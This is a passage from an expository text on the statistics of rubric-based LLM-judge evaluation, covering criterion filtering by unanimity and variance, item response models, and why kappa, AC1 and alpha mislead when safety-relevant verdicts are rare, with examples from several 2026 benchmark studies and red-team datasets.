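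One early method created the missing variance by comparing two groups. In 1966, Cox and Vargas proposed an index equal to the share of students who answer an item correctly after teaching minus the share who did so before. An item that everyone fails before and everyone passes after has no variance in either group, yet it gets the highest score, 1. Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, objected that such indices still depend on the populations tested. If the class already knew the material before the lesson, the same item would score 0, so the comparison is informative only if one group lacks the skill.

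Whether to keep a constant criterion also depends on the purpose of the score. A criterion that every system meets can't affect their ranking, so Woodson's view fits a leaderboard well. Popham and Husek's view fits a test against a fixed standard. If a medical model has to satisfy ten safety requirements and satisfies all of them, deleting those criteria because they are constant would leave no record that it met the standard.

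### Filtering by unanimity and variance

For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports from ten commercial research products on each of 104 financial questions. Language models wrote 14,450 yes/no criteria from these reports, and three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, applied them. Luan and colleagues kept only the 3,687 criteria, about a quarter, on which all three judges agreed for all ten reports on the question. They then removed the 1,087 criteria that had the same verdict on all ten reports, which left 2,600. Of those removed, 1,056 were always met and 31 never were.

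Removing the constant criteria did not change the ranking of the products, but it lowered their pass rates. The best product, Kimi, fell from 69.95% to 58.58%, and the weakest, Perplexity, fell from 44.32% to 22.23%. Each product lost the same 1,056 passes, so the gap between first and last grew only because there were fewer criteria in total. Someone who wanted to know whether the reports covered the basics would need the deleted criteria, and without them every product looks worse than it did on the full set.

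Luan and colleagues also compared the judges with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts. When the judges were unanimous, the analysts were also unanimous 83.4% of the time, and when both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time. This is good evidence that people can reproduce the judges' unanimous verdicts, but it doesn't show that the constant criteria are trivial, because ten independent reports without a failure are compatible with failure rates of up to 26%.

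The benchmark team tested the variance filter by using seven of the ten products to select criteria, then ranking all ten on those criteria. Across the 120 possible splits, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.978 with the original ranking. The filter therefore doesn't overfit to the products used to select the criteria, at least when ranking products. However, the held-out products were similar to the others and answered the same questions, so this check provides little evidence about criteria that only an unusual report would trigger.

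Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, a project with several of the same researchers, criticize the unanimity rule. Suppose each of K judges makes independent mistakes at a rate of ε, and there are M systems. The chance that a criterion survives is:

chance of survival = [(1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ]ᴹ

The expression in brackets is the chance that all the judges are right or all are wrong about one response. Because it is raised to the power M, a criterion is less likely to survive as the developer adds systems. The 25.5% survival rate with three judges and ten systems corresponds to an error rate of about 4.5%. At that rate, only 6.5% of criteria would survive with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40, even though the criteria and judges would be no worse.

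Chen and colleagues' own data suggest that the unanimity filter removes informative criteria at a higher rate than uninformative ones, whereas this formula treats the two rates as equal. For 843 criteria from the financial benchmark, they calculated that with ten systems, 27.3% would pass the unanimity filter, 81.4% would pass the variance filter and 18.0% would pass both. About half of the constant criteria would therefore pass the unanimity filter, compared with 22% of those that varied. The judges agreed more easily when every report called for the same verdict, as one would expect if the constant criteria contained few difficult cases. Selecting for agreement alone would therefore increase the share of constant criteria in the rubric.

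### CalibratedRubric step by step

CalibratedRubric replaces the two strict filters with graded ones. It first sorts each question into one of four types: evidence reasoning, decision support, high-risk constraint or creative work. The type determines how the system scores the criteria. In a decision-support task, for example, criteria about whether the advice is actionable count five times as much as others, and in a high-risk task, violations subtract points.

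The next step estimates how consistently the judges can apply each criterion, which Chen and colleagues call its measurability. They count the responses on which all the judges agree and combine the count with a uniform prior, which treats every agreement rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The result is a Beta distribution whose mean is:

measurability = (1 + number of agreements) / (2 + number of responses)

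In the main results, a criterion needs a score of at least 0.80. On ten responses, this threshold allows one disagreement, whereas the old filter allowed none. The calculation requires no human labels, but it needs at least three judges, because with two the score only repeats their pairwise agreement.

CalibratedRubric then fits the two-parameter model, with the systems in the role of students, and gives zero information to any criterion with constant verdicts. From the rest, it builds a rubric one criterion at a time. At each step it adds the criterion that most increases this sum:

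U = Σ π(θ) log(1 + total information at θ)

The sum runs over 41 quality levels, and π(θ) is the weight of each level under a normal distribution. Because of the logarithm, further information is worth less at a quality level that the rubric already measures well, which favours criteria that cover different parts of the range. Finally, each selected criterion gets a weight proportional to its average information over the systems' estimated range of quality. Rubric Response Theory also uses an item response model in training, to set the reward.

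On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark with human verdicts, the measurability filter raised the judges' kappa with the human majority from 0.604 to 0.743. Agreement also rose on two sets of financial tasks, but the reference verdicts there came from language models, so the legal result is stronger evidence that the filter improves agreement with people. The filter changes only which criteria count, so the gain doesn't show that the judges improved. The measurability score correlated much more weakly with agreement on the legal benchmark (0.127) than on the financial tasks (0.589 and 0.558).

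The legal data also differ from the dose example because both verdicts were common overall. Human annotators gave a positive verdict 47.1% of the time, and the judges did so more often, at 55.6% to 62.9%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not fully remove this mismatch.

On financial decision-support tasks, the selection step needed 49 criteria to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the reference ranking of 15 systems, while random selection needed 131. On evidence-reasoning tasks, the figures were 28 and 51. To avoid circularity, Chen and colleagues selected criteria from one half of the pool and took the reference ranking from the other half. Both methods used only criteria whose verdicts varied. Chen and colleagues measured success by the ranking, which constant criteria can't change, so this test could not have revealed any harm from leaving them out.

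The gain seems to come mostly from choosing criteria of suitable difficulty. A simpler model with the same discrimination for every criterion was the better choice by both standard measures of fit in five of six datasets, and the measures disagreed on the sixth. If all discriminations are equal, the most informative criteria are those whose difficulty is close to the average quality of the systems. Favoring these criteria makes sense for comparing typical systems, but it puts criteria with rare verdicts at a disadvantage. With a = 2 and a normal distribution of quality, the kidney criterion has average information of about 0.05, while an otherwise identical criterion with b = 0 has 0.61 and would get about twelve times the weight.

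### The dose criterion in this procedure

Suppose three judges apply the dose criterion to the developer's 500 answers. They agree on all 495 harmless ones and split on all five dangerous ones. The criterion's measurability is 496/502, or 0.988, far above the threshold of 0.80. If the judges also agreed on the five dangerous answers, it would be 501/502, or 0.998. A criterion that none of the 500 answers triggers gets the same score if the judges always agree. The score therefore can't distinguish a reliable criterion from an untested one, and it is only 0.01 lower when the judges split on every answer that triggers the criterion.

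The threshold is lenient in other ways too. With 500 answers, the judges could disagree on as many as 99 and the criterion would still pass, so the trigger rate could be almost 20% without the judges agreeing on a single trigger. A criterion can also pass with only three answers, because three agreements out of three give exactly 4/5.

If the developer knew which answers were dangerous, they could apply the same formula to those alone. The judges who split on all five would score 1/7, or 0.14. A criterion with no triggers would keep the prior mean of 0.5, with every value from 0 to 1 still equally likely, which describes the evidence much better than 0.998 does. The problem comes from pooling the two kinds of answers rather than from the formula, because harmless answers outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1.

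The procedure gives the untested criterion a measurability of 0.998, then assigns it zero information and excludes it. It treats a trivial criterion the same way. The zero is a convention for constant verdicts, not an estimate of how the criterion would behave on dangerous answers. Chen and colleagues prove that their selection never keeps a criterion that the old variance filter would reject, so the more elaborate model doesn't give untested criteria the second chance that the filter in *RAR²* does.

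The procedure could even keep the worse of two criteria. If the judges split two to one on the dangerous answers, the majority verdict might be "unmet" for some of them. The criterion would then have a little variance and could be selected, although the judges can't apply it consistently to dangerous answers. The procedure would drop the untested criterion, which the judges might apply well.

Criteria on which better systems do worse are also at risk. The theory treats these as noise, because a high score on them lowers the estimate of overall quality. But suppose stronger medical models name a specific dose more often, while weaker ones just tell the user to see a doctor. The stronger models would have more opportunities to give a dangerous dose, so they would score worse on a useful safety criterion.

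Chen and colleagues' results include a warning about high-risk tasks. In a pool of six systems, the strict filter they used for comparison retained no high-risk criteria at all. Their own method retained some and ranked the systems better than random selection did. They also state that safety-critical tasks need a different objective, which would minimize the expected cost of violations that pass undetected:

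expected cost = Σ (cost of a violation × chance that it passes undetected)

They did not test this, because their benchmarks include no cost estimates. The formula would still treat the dose criterion quite differently than item information does. If the judge catches 60% of dangerous doses, undetected ones make up 0.4% of answers at a trigger rate of 1% and 20% at a trigger rate of 50%. A high cost could justify keeping the criterion even at the 1% rate, but the developer would have to know the judge's sensitivity and the trigger rate in the new setting.

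### Information in the wrong place

A rubric's scores can also vary widely in the calibration sample and still provide little information where the developer needs it. Schmidt and colleagues study rerankers, search tools that put the most useful of a set of candidate documents at the top. Users mostly see the top ten, but each query's candidate pool contains 150 documents or more, many of them irrelevant. Criteria that separate relevant from irrelevant documents will have high variance in the pool, even if they don't separate good documents from excellent ones.

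Schmidt and colleagues measured this by dividing the rubric's average information at the ten best documents for each query by its peak information. A value of 1 would mean that the rubric is most precise where the best documents are. The values were between 0.52 and 0.75 on three collections, but only 0.35 and 0.45 on TREC-DL, depending on the judge. On TREC-DL, the rubric was more informative about the top ten that the rerankers chose (0.51 and 0.55) than about the ideal top ten, so its information peaked at a quality level below that of the best documents.

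A likely reason is a gap in difficulty between the two hardest criteria. With one judge, 14.8% of the candidate documents on TREC-DL had at least a 50% chance of meeting the criterion for a direct answer, compared with 5.1% on the first collection. The criterion for thorough treatment had a difficulty of 7.27 with that judge, far above any other. The best documents probably met four of the criteria and failed the fifth, so the judge's verdicts on them hardly differed. Dropping the criterion for useful information raised the ratio only modestly, from 0.407 to 0.446. No selection from these five criteria could fill the gap between the two hardest.

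The researchers also tested rubrics that were deliberately too easy or too hard. They combined 16 rubrics with five versions of the document-ranking prompt and checked whether any clear difference between two rerankers reversed. This happened in 20 of 6,004 comparisons. Seventeen of the reversals came from the rubric with only easy criteria, two from the one with only hard criteria, and one from a rubric that ignored the query. None came from rubrics that still measured relevance and had criteria of varying difficulty.

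Even the easy rubric reversed only 17 of its 380 comparisons (4.5%), but in this method a separate tournament between documents determines their order for each query, and the rubric only sets how far apart their scores are. A system that relied on the rubric alone would lack this protection. The experiment still supports checking information at the quality levels that matter for the decision, which are the best documents for a search tool and the dangerous answers for the dose criterion. An average over the whole sample hardly reflects those dangerous answers.

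### Item response models of the judge

The model so far describes criteria and responses, and its estimates absorb the judge's mistakes. Researchers can also model the judge directly. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight language models grade students' answers to science questions. Their analysis treats the graders as the test-takers and each answer as an item, which a grader gets right by matching an expert's label. A difficult answer is one that most of the models misgrade.

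The models' accuracy fell at very different rates as the answers became more difficult. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.1%. On the second-hardest fifth in the other dataset, OpenChat-3.5 still graded 67.2% correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B was close to zero. Even some models with similar overall scores declined at considerably different rates. Accuracy on the hardest answers is very low partly because the same models' mistakes define which answers are difficult. The differences between models are more meaningful, and their rates of decline correlated at 0.838 across the two datasets.

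Overall accuracy can therefore hide how well a judge detects rare faults. If dangerous doses are among the difficult cases, two judges with the same accuracy on ordinary answers could differ greatly in their sensitivity to those doses. This analysis detects such differences because it uses expert labels and includes enough difficult answers. The estimates of difficulty were less stable than those of the graders' ability. When the researchers split the 17 graders into two groups, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at about 0.79, while ability estimates from two halves of the answers correlated at more than 0.99.

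The cases that are hard to judge may also differ between people and models. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the same team compared 17 model judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each summary, the strictness of each rater and the dimension being rated, then looked at how far the actual ratings were from its predictions. Large deviations indicate that a case was hard to judge, or that the statistical model is missing something about it.

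Estimates of summary quality from people and models correlated at 0.372, but the sizes of the deviations correlated at only 0.145. When the team used just the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for difficulty. Noise must account for some of this, because deviations based on a few ratings are imprecise. The clearest difference was on consistency, which here means factual agreement with the source. By the team's measure, 74.7% of the consistency ratings were hard for the models, compared with 50.8% for people. A wrong dose is a similar factual error, so a judge's agreement with people on general quality is weak evidence that it will detect one.

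Such diagnostics still depend on the responses in the sample, as KR-20 did in Zhu's simulation. Choi and colleagues, for example, require a judge to have a reliability above 0.7, calculated as the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average estimation error. If a judge just reached 0.7 on one sample and the next had a quarter of the variance and the same error, its reliability would fall to 0.37. Choi and colleagues would interpret the low value as a fundamental limitation of the judge model, although only the answers had changed.

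## Agreement data from the same criterion on different samples

When a judge moves from a sample with almost no triggers to one with many, its agreement with itself can fall while its chance-corrected agreement rises. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports data of this kind for six language models. One of its six yes/no criteria was whether an answer refused the user's request. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. The advice set contains its answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether someone qualifies for a credit card. The violence set contains its answers to 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

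Google Translate put every question and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and each judge graded all six versions. A translated refusal is still a refusal, so a consistent judge would give the same verdict each time. The researchers measured this with raw agreement and with alpha, a coefficient devised by Klaus Krippendorff:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

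The expected disagreement is how much the verdicts would disagree if they were all shuffled among the answers. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when the verdicts match no better than shuffled ones. In a large sample of yes/no verdicts, alpha equals the intraclass correlation discussed earlier.

Refusals were almost absent from the advice set and common in the violence set:

| Judge | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
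|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 | 93.70% | 0.86 |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.78% | 0.67 | 99.35% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |

All six judges had higher raw agreement on the advice set, but none had a higher alpha there. The pattern was the same between judges. On the English versions, different judges gave the same verdict 99.77% of the time for advice (alpha 0.40) and 95.47% of the time for violence (alpha 0.90).

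A single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts would produce Command-A's figures on the advice set. The verdicts on the answer that received it would differ in five of its 15 pairs of versions, which lowers the average agreement over 300 answers to 99.89%. Alpha would be exactly 0, because shuffling the verdicts creates the same amount of disagreement wherever the one "yes" lands. Command-A had almost no refusals to recognize in this set, so the result is no evidence that it recognizes them badly. On the violence set, where it probably saw a few dozen, its alpha was 0.91.

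Gemini is the main exception, with an alpha of 0.86 on the advice set. Its figures are consistent with a "yes" on one answer in all six languages and a single "yes" on another answer. Claude Haiku's figures also imply about seven "yes" verdicts, but scattered over several answers, and its alpha was only 0.16. Alpha therefore reflects a real difference between the two judges that raw agreement hardly shows. But Gemini's high alpha seems to depend on a single refusal, and without that answer it would also be 0.

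### What else differs between the two sets

The sets differ in subject and size as well as in their share of refusals. The violence set is much smaller, and GPT-4o-mini mostly answered it with refusals or standard disclaimers, which may be easier to recognize than a hedged refusal to give financial advice. Some of the rise in alpha could come from these differences.

A second experiment partly deals with this problem by keeping the subject fixed. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each advice answer in ten ways, for example more formally, more cautiously or more briefly, and the judges graded the resulting 3,000 English versions. For refusal, Command-A's alpha was 0.66, GPT-4o-mini's was 0.74, and all six judges were between 0.63 and 0.82. Raw agreement was slightly lower than with the translations for every judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the steadier alphas to a more balanced mix of verdicts,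 though the figures imply that "yes" still made up only about 0.8% of Command-A's verdicts and 1.9% of GPT-4o-mini's. That small number of refusals was enough to move Command-A's alpha from 0 to 0.66 without a change of subject. The comparison is imperfect, because rewording an answer is a different test from translating it, and Gemini's alpha fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

The subject of the samples can also affect how consistent a judge is. For the criterion that an answer explains its decision, Claude Haiku had an agreement of 98.74% and an alpha of 0.97 on the advice set, but 70.30% and 0.20 on the violence set. Both verdicts were common in both sets, so the drop can't be due to one verdict being rare. Haiku was less consistent about whether answers to violent requests explained themselves. A fall in both agreement and alpha probably means that the judge's behaviour has changed. If they move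 in opposite directions, the first thing to check is how often each verdict occurs.

### Identical verdicts with different causes

GPT-4o-mini also gave the same verdict every time on whether answers in the advice set were safe. As with refusal, agreement was 100% and alpha was undefined, but the cause is probably different. The other judges also found almost no refusals, but Claude Haiku rated most of the same answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields.

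The instructions support Haiku's reading, because their examples of unsafe content include advice in regulated fields where bad guidance can do harm. GPT-4o-mini seems not to have applied this part of the criterion. It was also grading its own answers, which could have made it lenient. On the violence set, its agreement on safety fell to 84.61%, with an alpha of 0.50. A developer who had seen only the advice set would have had as much reason to trust it on safety as on refusal.

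A judge can become more consistent by giving a worse verdict. In one example, GPT-4o-mini predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence, without a disclaimer. Gemini rated the English version safe and the Hindi version unsafe, and the human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. Gemini would have been more consistent if it had rated both versions safe, but both ratings would have been wrong.

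### The dispute over kappa

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high raw agreement with a low alpha reflects how common one verdict is, not how reliable the judge is. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether that is the right conclusion, mostly with reference to Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

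*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items. They both pass 85 items, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10, so they agree on 90%. If they had judged independently at those rates, they would both pass 81% of the items and both fail 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44.

Raters who agree on nine items out of ten can have a kappa of only 0.44, which Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher, at the same level of agreement, for raters who use the verdicts at very different rates. For example, two raters who agree on 60 of 100 items have a kappa of 0.13 if one passes 60 items and the other 70, but 0.26 if one passes 60 and the other 30.

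*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed a more stable coefficient, AC1, to avoid these results. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) explain in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* that Gwet objects to kappa's chance term because it treats every verdict as if the rater had assigned it at random, even though competent raters don't guess on easy items. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for yes/no verdicts is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. In Jarmak's example this term is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.88. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is the better choice.

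The two chance terms behave in opposite ways. As the verdicts become more uniform, kappa's rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. If the raters pass equal shares of the items, as in the table below, the terms always add up to 1:

| Both pass / split / both fail | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 10 / 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 / 10 / 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
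| 100 / 0 / 0 | 100% | undefined | 1.00 |

In a 2002 defense of kappa quoted by Moons and Vandervieren, Helena Kraemer and colleagues replied that high reliability is very hard to achieve for any measure "in a very homogeneous population". On this view there is no paradox, because reliability means telling items apart despite error, and when the items hardly differ, even a small error is large by comparison. Krippendorff similarly holds, for alpha, that data without variation provide no evidence of reliability. Jarmak applies this to two graders that pass everything, whose kappa is undefined rather than perfect because they have never shown that they can tell a defect from a success.

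The third row of the table best supports that position. The raters in that row never agree on a failure, yet their AC1 is slightly higher than that of the raters who agree on five. If the failures were dangerous doses, a developer using AC1 would prefer the pair that never agreed on one. The last row is worse, because two judges that ignore the answers get a perfect score.

However, Feinstein, Cicchetti and Gwet are right that a low kappa is easy to misread. A kappa of 0.44 looks like a measure of the raters' quality, and many researchers apply fixed cut-offs to kappa, but even the good judge from the earlier model would score only 0.48 at a trigger rate of 1%. The 90% agreement is the right figure for estimating how often a second rater would change the verdict on similar items, and AC1 reflects it better than kappa does. As Jarmak notes, kappas from samples with different shares of each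 verdict aren't directly comparable, so a kappa should be reported with those shares.

### Why neither coefficient gives the sensitivity

The developer wants to know how likely the judge is to flag a dangerous answer. Two verdicts per item can't determine this, whichever coefficient summarizes them. If both raters have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, the data provide only two numbers, how often a rater fails an item and how often both raters do. The disagreement formula has three unknowns (the trigger rate, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate), so many combinations of values fit the data equally well.

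In Jarmak's example, each rater fails 10% of the items and both fail 5%. These two pairs of raters would be expected to produce exactly that result:

| | Raters who miss failures | Raters who raise false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Items that should fail | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 97% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 5.4% |
| Kappa on the original 100 items | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| AC1 on the original 100 items | 0.88 | 0.88 |
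| Kappa if half the items should fail | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The first pair of raters misses half of the failures, a serious weakness that 0.88 doesn't reflect. The second pair catches nearly all of them, so 0.44 greatly understates how well it would do on a balanced sample. Each side of the dispute is right about one of these pairs, but the original verdicts don't show which pair the developer has.

A third rater would add the share of items that all three fail, which Dawid and Skene's method can use to estimate the three unknowns. But that estimate assumes the raters make independent mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. It is simpler to read the disputed items. All ten should fail if the raters are like the first pair, and almost none should if they are like the second.

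Expert labels remove the uncertainty about which items should fail, but a coefficient calculated from them still depends on the sample. Jarmak describes a grader that flags 80% of defects and 15% of acceptable items. On Jarmak's validation set of 40 defects and 80 acceptable items, its verdicts match the experts' on 83% of items, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.69. If only 2% of the items were defective, the same grader would match the experts on 85%, but kappa would fall to 0.14 and AC1 would rise to 0.82. Jarmak therefore recommends reporting error rates separately for defects and acceptable items, because those rates don't depend on the mix of items.

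### Agreement on each verdict

Without expert labels, the nearest equivalent is to calculate agreement separately for each verdict, as Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended in a 1990 companion article to resolve their paradoxes. Failures are the flags here, so agreement on failures is the positive agreement described earlier. In Jarmak's example, each rater fails ten items and the other confirms five of them, so agreement is 50% on failures and 85/90, or 94%, on passes. In the third row of the kappa table, agreement on passes is 95%, but agreement on failures is 0% because the raters never fail the same item, which AC1 does not reflect.

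It also explains most of the kappa paradox. When both raters fail a share m of the items, kappa is:

kappa = (agreement on failures − m) / (1 − m)

With 50% agreement on failures and m = 0.1, kappa is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. As failures become rarer, m approaches zero and kappa approaches the agreement on failures. A low kappa in a sample with few failures therefore means that when one rater fails an item, the other usually doesn't. It reflects little of the agreement on passes, which makes up nearly all of the raw agreement.

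The same calculation makes the refusal data easier to interpret. If Command-A gave one stray "yes" on the advice set, its agreement was 0% for "yes" and 99.94% for "no". Gemini's likely pattern gives 86% for "yes". The 0% comes from a single "yes" verdict and the 86% from seven, so the percentages should be reported with their counts. GPT-4o-mini never returned "yes", so its agreement on that verdict is undefined, which is correct because the sample didn't test it.

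Agreement by verdict still can't separate missed failures from false alarms. Both pairs of raters in the previous table have 50% agreement on failures, one because each rater misses half of them and the other because about half of the failures they report are false. But it does show which verdict the raters fail to reproduce, which matters more for a safety criterion than an average over both verdicts.

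### Averages over a whole rubric

Evaluators often want one agreement figure for a rubric with many criteria. They cannot get it by averaging the kappas if any criterion has a constant verdict, because that criterion's kappa is undefined. Moons and Vandervieren describe an alternative called pooling, which averages the observed agreement and the chance agreement over all criteria, then puts those two averages into the kappa formula. In a simulation study they cite, the pooled kappa was almost always closer to the true value than the averaged kappa was.

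Pooling is useful because it keeps untested criteria from changing a rubric's apparent reliability. Suppose a rubric contains the criterion from Jarmak's example and another that both raters pass on all 100 items. Average raw agreement rises from 90% to 95%. An analyst who averaged the kappas would have to choose a value for the constant criterion, and the average would be 0.72 if that value were 1 and 0.22 if it were 0. The pooled kappa is (0.95 − 0.91) / 0.09, which is still 0.44. The developer should list constant criteria separately, because the pooled figure doesn't show that they exist.

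A nearly constant rating can itself be a finding. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) had two raters score 89 models trained on satellite and other Earth data, and they report both kappa and AC1. They treat highly consistent ratings as information about the field, such as the fact that almost none of the models had a permanent archive. This is reasonable if the raters would have recognized an exception, which is easier to assume for an archive than for a misplaced decimal point.

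### Rare penalties among human graders

People who grade with rubrics produce the same pattern. Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Exposía*, published a dataset from a computer science course in which students wrote research proposals and reviewed each other's work. Instructors graded 110 of the student reviews against 24 criteria during the semester, and a second group of instructors graded them again afterwards. Five of the criteria deduct a point for an error in the review:

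| Error | Share of grades with a penalty | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 16% | 86% | 0.40 |
| Vague criticism | 7% | 91% | 0.12 |
| Out of scope | 4% | 93% | −0.03 |
| Missing reference | 2% | 96% | −0.01 |
| Contradiction | 2% | 98% | 0.00 |

As the penalties become rarer, raw agreement rises from 86% to 98% and alpha falls from 0.40 to about zero. An instructor who penalizes 2% of 110 reviews penalizes about two, and an alpha of zero means the other instructor almost never penalized the same ones. The pattern also appeared when two members of the second group graded the same 60 reviews. Agreement was 80% for neglect (alpha 0.22) and 95% for contradiction (alpha −0.02).

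This is weaker evidence than the refusal data, because the table compares different criteria. Contradictions may be harder to recognize than neglect, as well as rarer. The two groups also had different instructions. Only the first had to resolve doubts in the student's favour, since grades were at stake.

Alpha can be well above zero even when one verdict is rare, though. The instructors also graded 55 draft proposals, and only 3% of their grades for the number of pages were the rarer verdict. Agreement was 98%, the same as for contradiction, but alpha was 0.66, because pages are easy to count and the instructors mostly marked down the same proposals. For whether students had used the required template, the rarer verdict made up 2% of grades and agreement was 96%, but alpha was −0.01. Zyska and colleagues traced this to an unclear rule. Some graders had marked down students who used the template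 but made superficial changes, such as renaming chapter headings.

The criterion that a proposal includes its metadata had an alpha of −0.10 because one grader misunderstood the check. All the proposals contained metadata, but this grader marked it as missing in some of them. Correcting the misunderstanding would have raised agreement to 100% and made alpha undefined, but the course would still have had no evidence that its graders could spot missing metadata.

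Alpha is also unstable when low grades are so rare. For the criterion on a review's language, it was −0.06 between the two groups and 0.38 within the second group, although low grades were rare in both comparisons (6% and 4%). In the smaller comparison, 4% is about five of 120 grades, so one more shared low grade could change alpha considerably. Neither value is a good estimate of how reliably instructors judge language.

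Zyska and colleagues regard alpha as misleading for such uneven criteria and rely mainly on raw agreement, weighted by the size of the difference when a scale has more than two levels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the same pattern but warned against relying on raw agreement. Each choice suits a different purpose. Raw agreement is useful for judging how much a student's total depends on who graded the review, because a penalty that instructors rarely impose affects few totals.

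Raw agreement is a poor guide to whether a language model could take over the grading. On the review criteria, the instructors' weighted agreement with each other averaged 0.88, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 each reached 0.90 with the instructors. Zyska and colleagues warn that when human grades are uncertain, a model can appear to match people as well as people match each other, so they base their main comparison on the distributions of scores. Rare penalties make the problem worse, because a model that never deducted a point for a contradiction would match the instructors about 98% of the time.

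The penalties also have to be fair to the students who receive them. Despite the 98% agreement, a student who lost a point for a contradiction would almost certainly have kept it if the other instructor had graded the work.

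## Red-team data and rare events in deployment

An ordinary sample contains few triggers, so developers often look for them by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. Red-team data are the resulting prompts and responses. The testers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures and often keep only the ones that do, which can bring the trigger rate close to 100%. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) ran an automated red-teaming system on 45 starting prompts and got a confirmed failure from every one. Triggers are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bad responses to such messages would trigger a safety criterion, and these must be rarer still.

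Suppose the developer of the dose criterion builds a red-team set of 500 answers, 475 of which recommend a dangerous dose. These answers are still triggers, because they call for the verdict that is rare in ordinary use. But "unmet" is the common verdict in this set, so the term for harmless answers is now the one that almost disappears from the disagreement formula. If the developer knows which answers are dangerous, the set gives a good estimate of the judge's sensitivity to them but very little information about false alarms. A judge that flags everything would agree with itself 100% of the time and be right about 95% of the set, but it would raise 495 false alarms on the ordinary sample. Even a judge that passes all 25 harmless answers in the red-team set could have a false alarm rate of up to 11%.

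### Requests that nearly all get one label

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, combined 6,675 requests for help with malicious software or other harmful activity from eight published collections. Five language models from different companies labelled each request "code" if it asked for a working program, or "knowledge" if it asked for an explanation. These judges sorted requests instead of grading responses, but the statistics work the same way. All five returned a label for 6,552 of the requests. For the seven larger collections, the table shows how often pairs of judges gave the same label, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

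| Collection | "Code" by majority vote | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,993 of 1,995 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RMCBench | 473 of 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| MalwareBench | 320 of 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RedCode | 160 of 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| CySecBench | 702 of 1,820 | 0.839 | 0.664 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 of 1,377 | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| AdvBench | 123 of 520 | 0.963 | 0.910 |

In the first four collections, nearly every request got the same label. Agreement runs from 0.85 to 0.99, but kappa is slightly negative. The clearest comparison is between RedCode and CySecBench, where the same judges applied the same criterion and agreed about equally often, but kappa is −0.081 for RedCode and 0.664 for CySecBench.

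RedCode's kappa follows from two counts. The judges were unanimous on 100 requests and split four to one on the other 60. So 60 of the 800 labels, or 7.5%, were "knowledge", and no two judges gave that label to the same request. With zero agreement on that label, the earlier formula gives (0 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075), or −0.081. As before, kappa can't show whether the 60 dissents were stray errors or correct readings that the other four judges missed.

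Young and Moody regard kappa as uninformative when one label covers more than 95% of a collection, and they recommend reporting observed agreement in such cases. But observed agreement on RedCode is no evidence that the judges would recognize a "knowledge" request written in its style, because no RedCode request received that label by majority vote. The evidence that the judges can tell the two labels apart comes from the three mixed collections.

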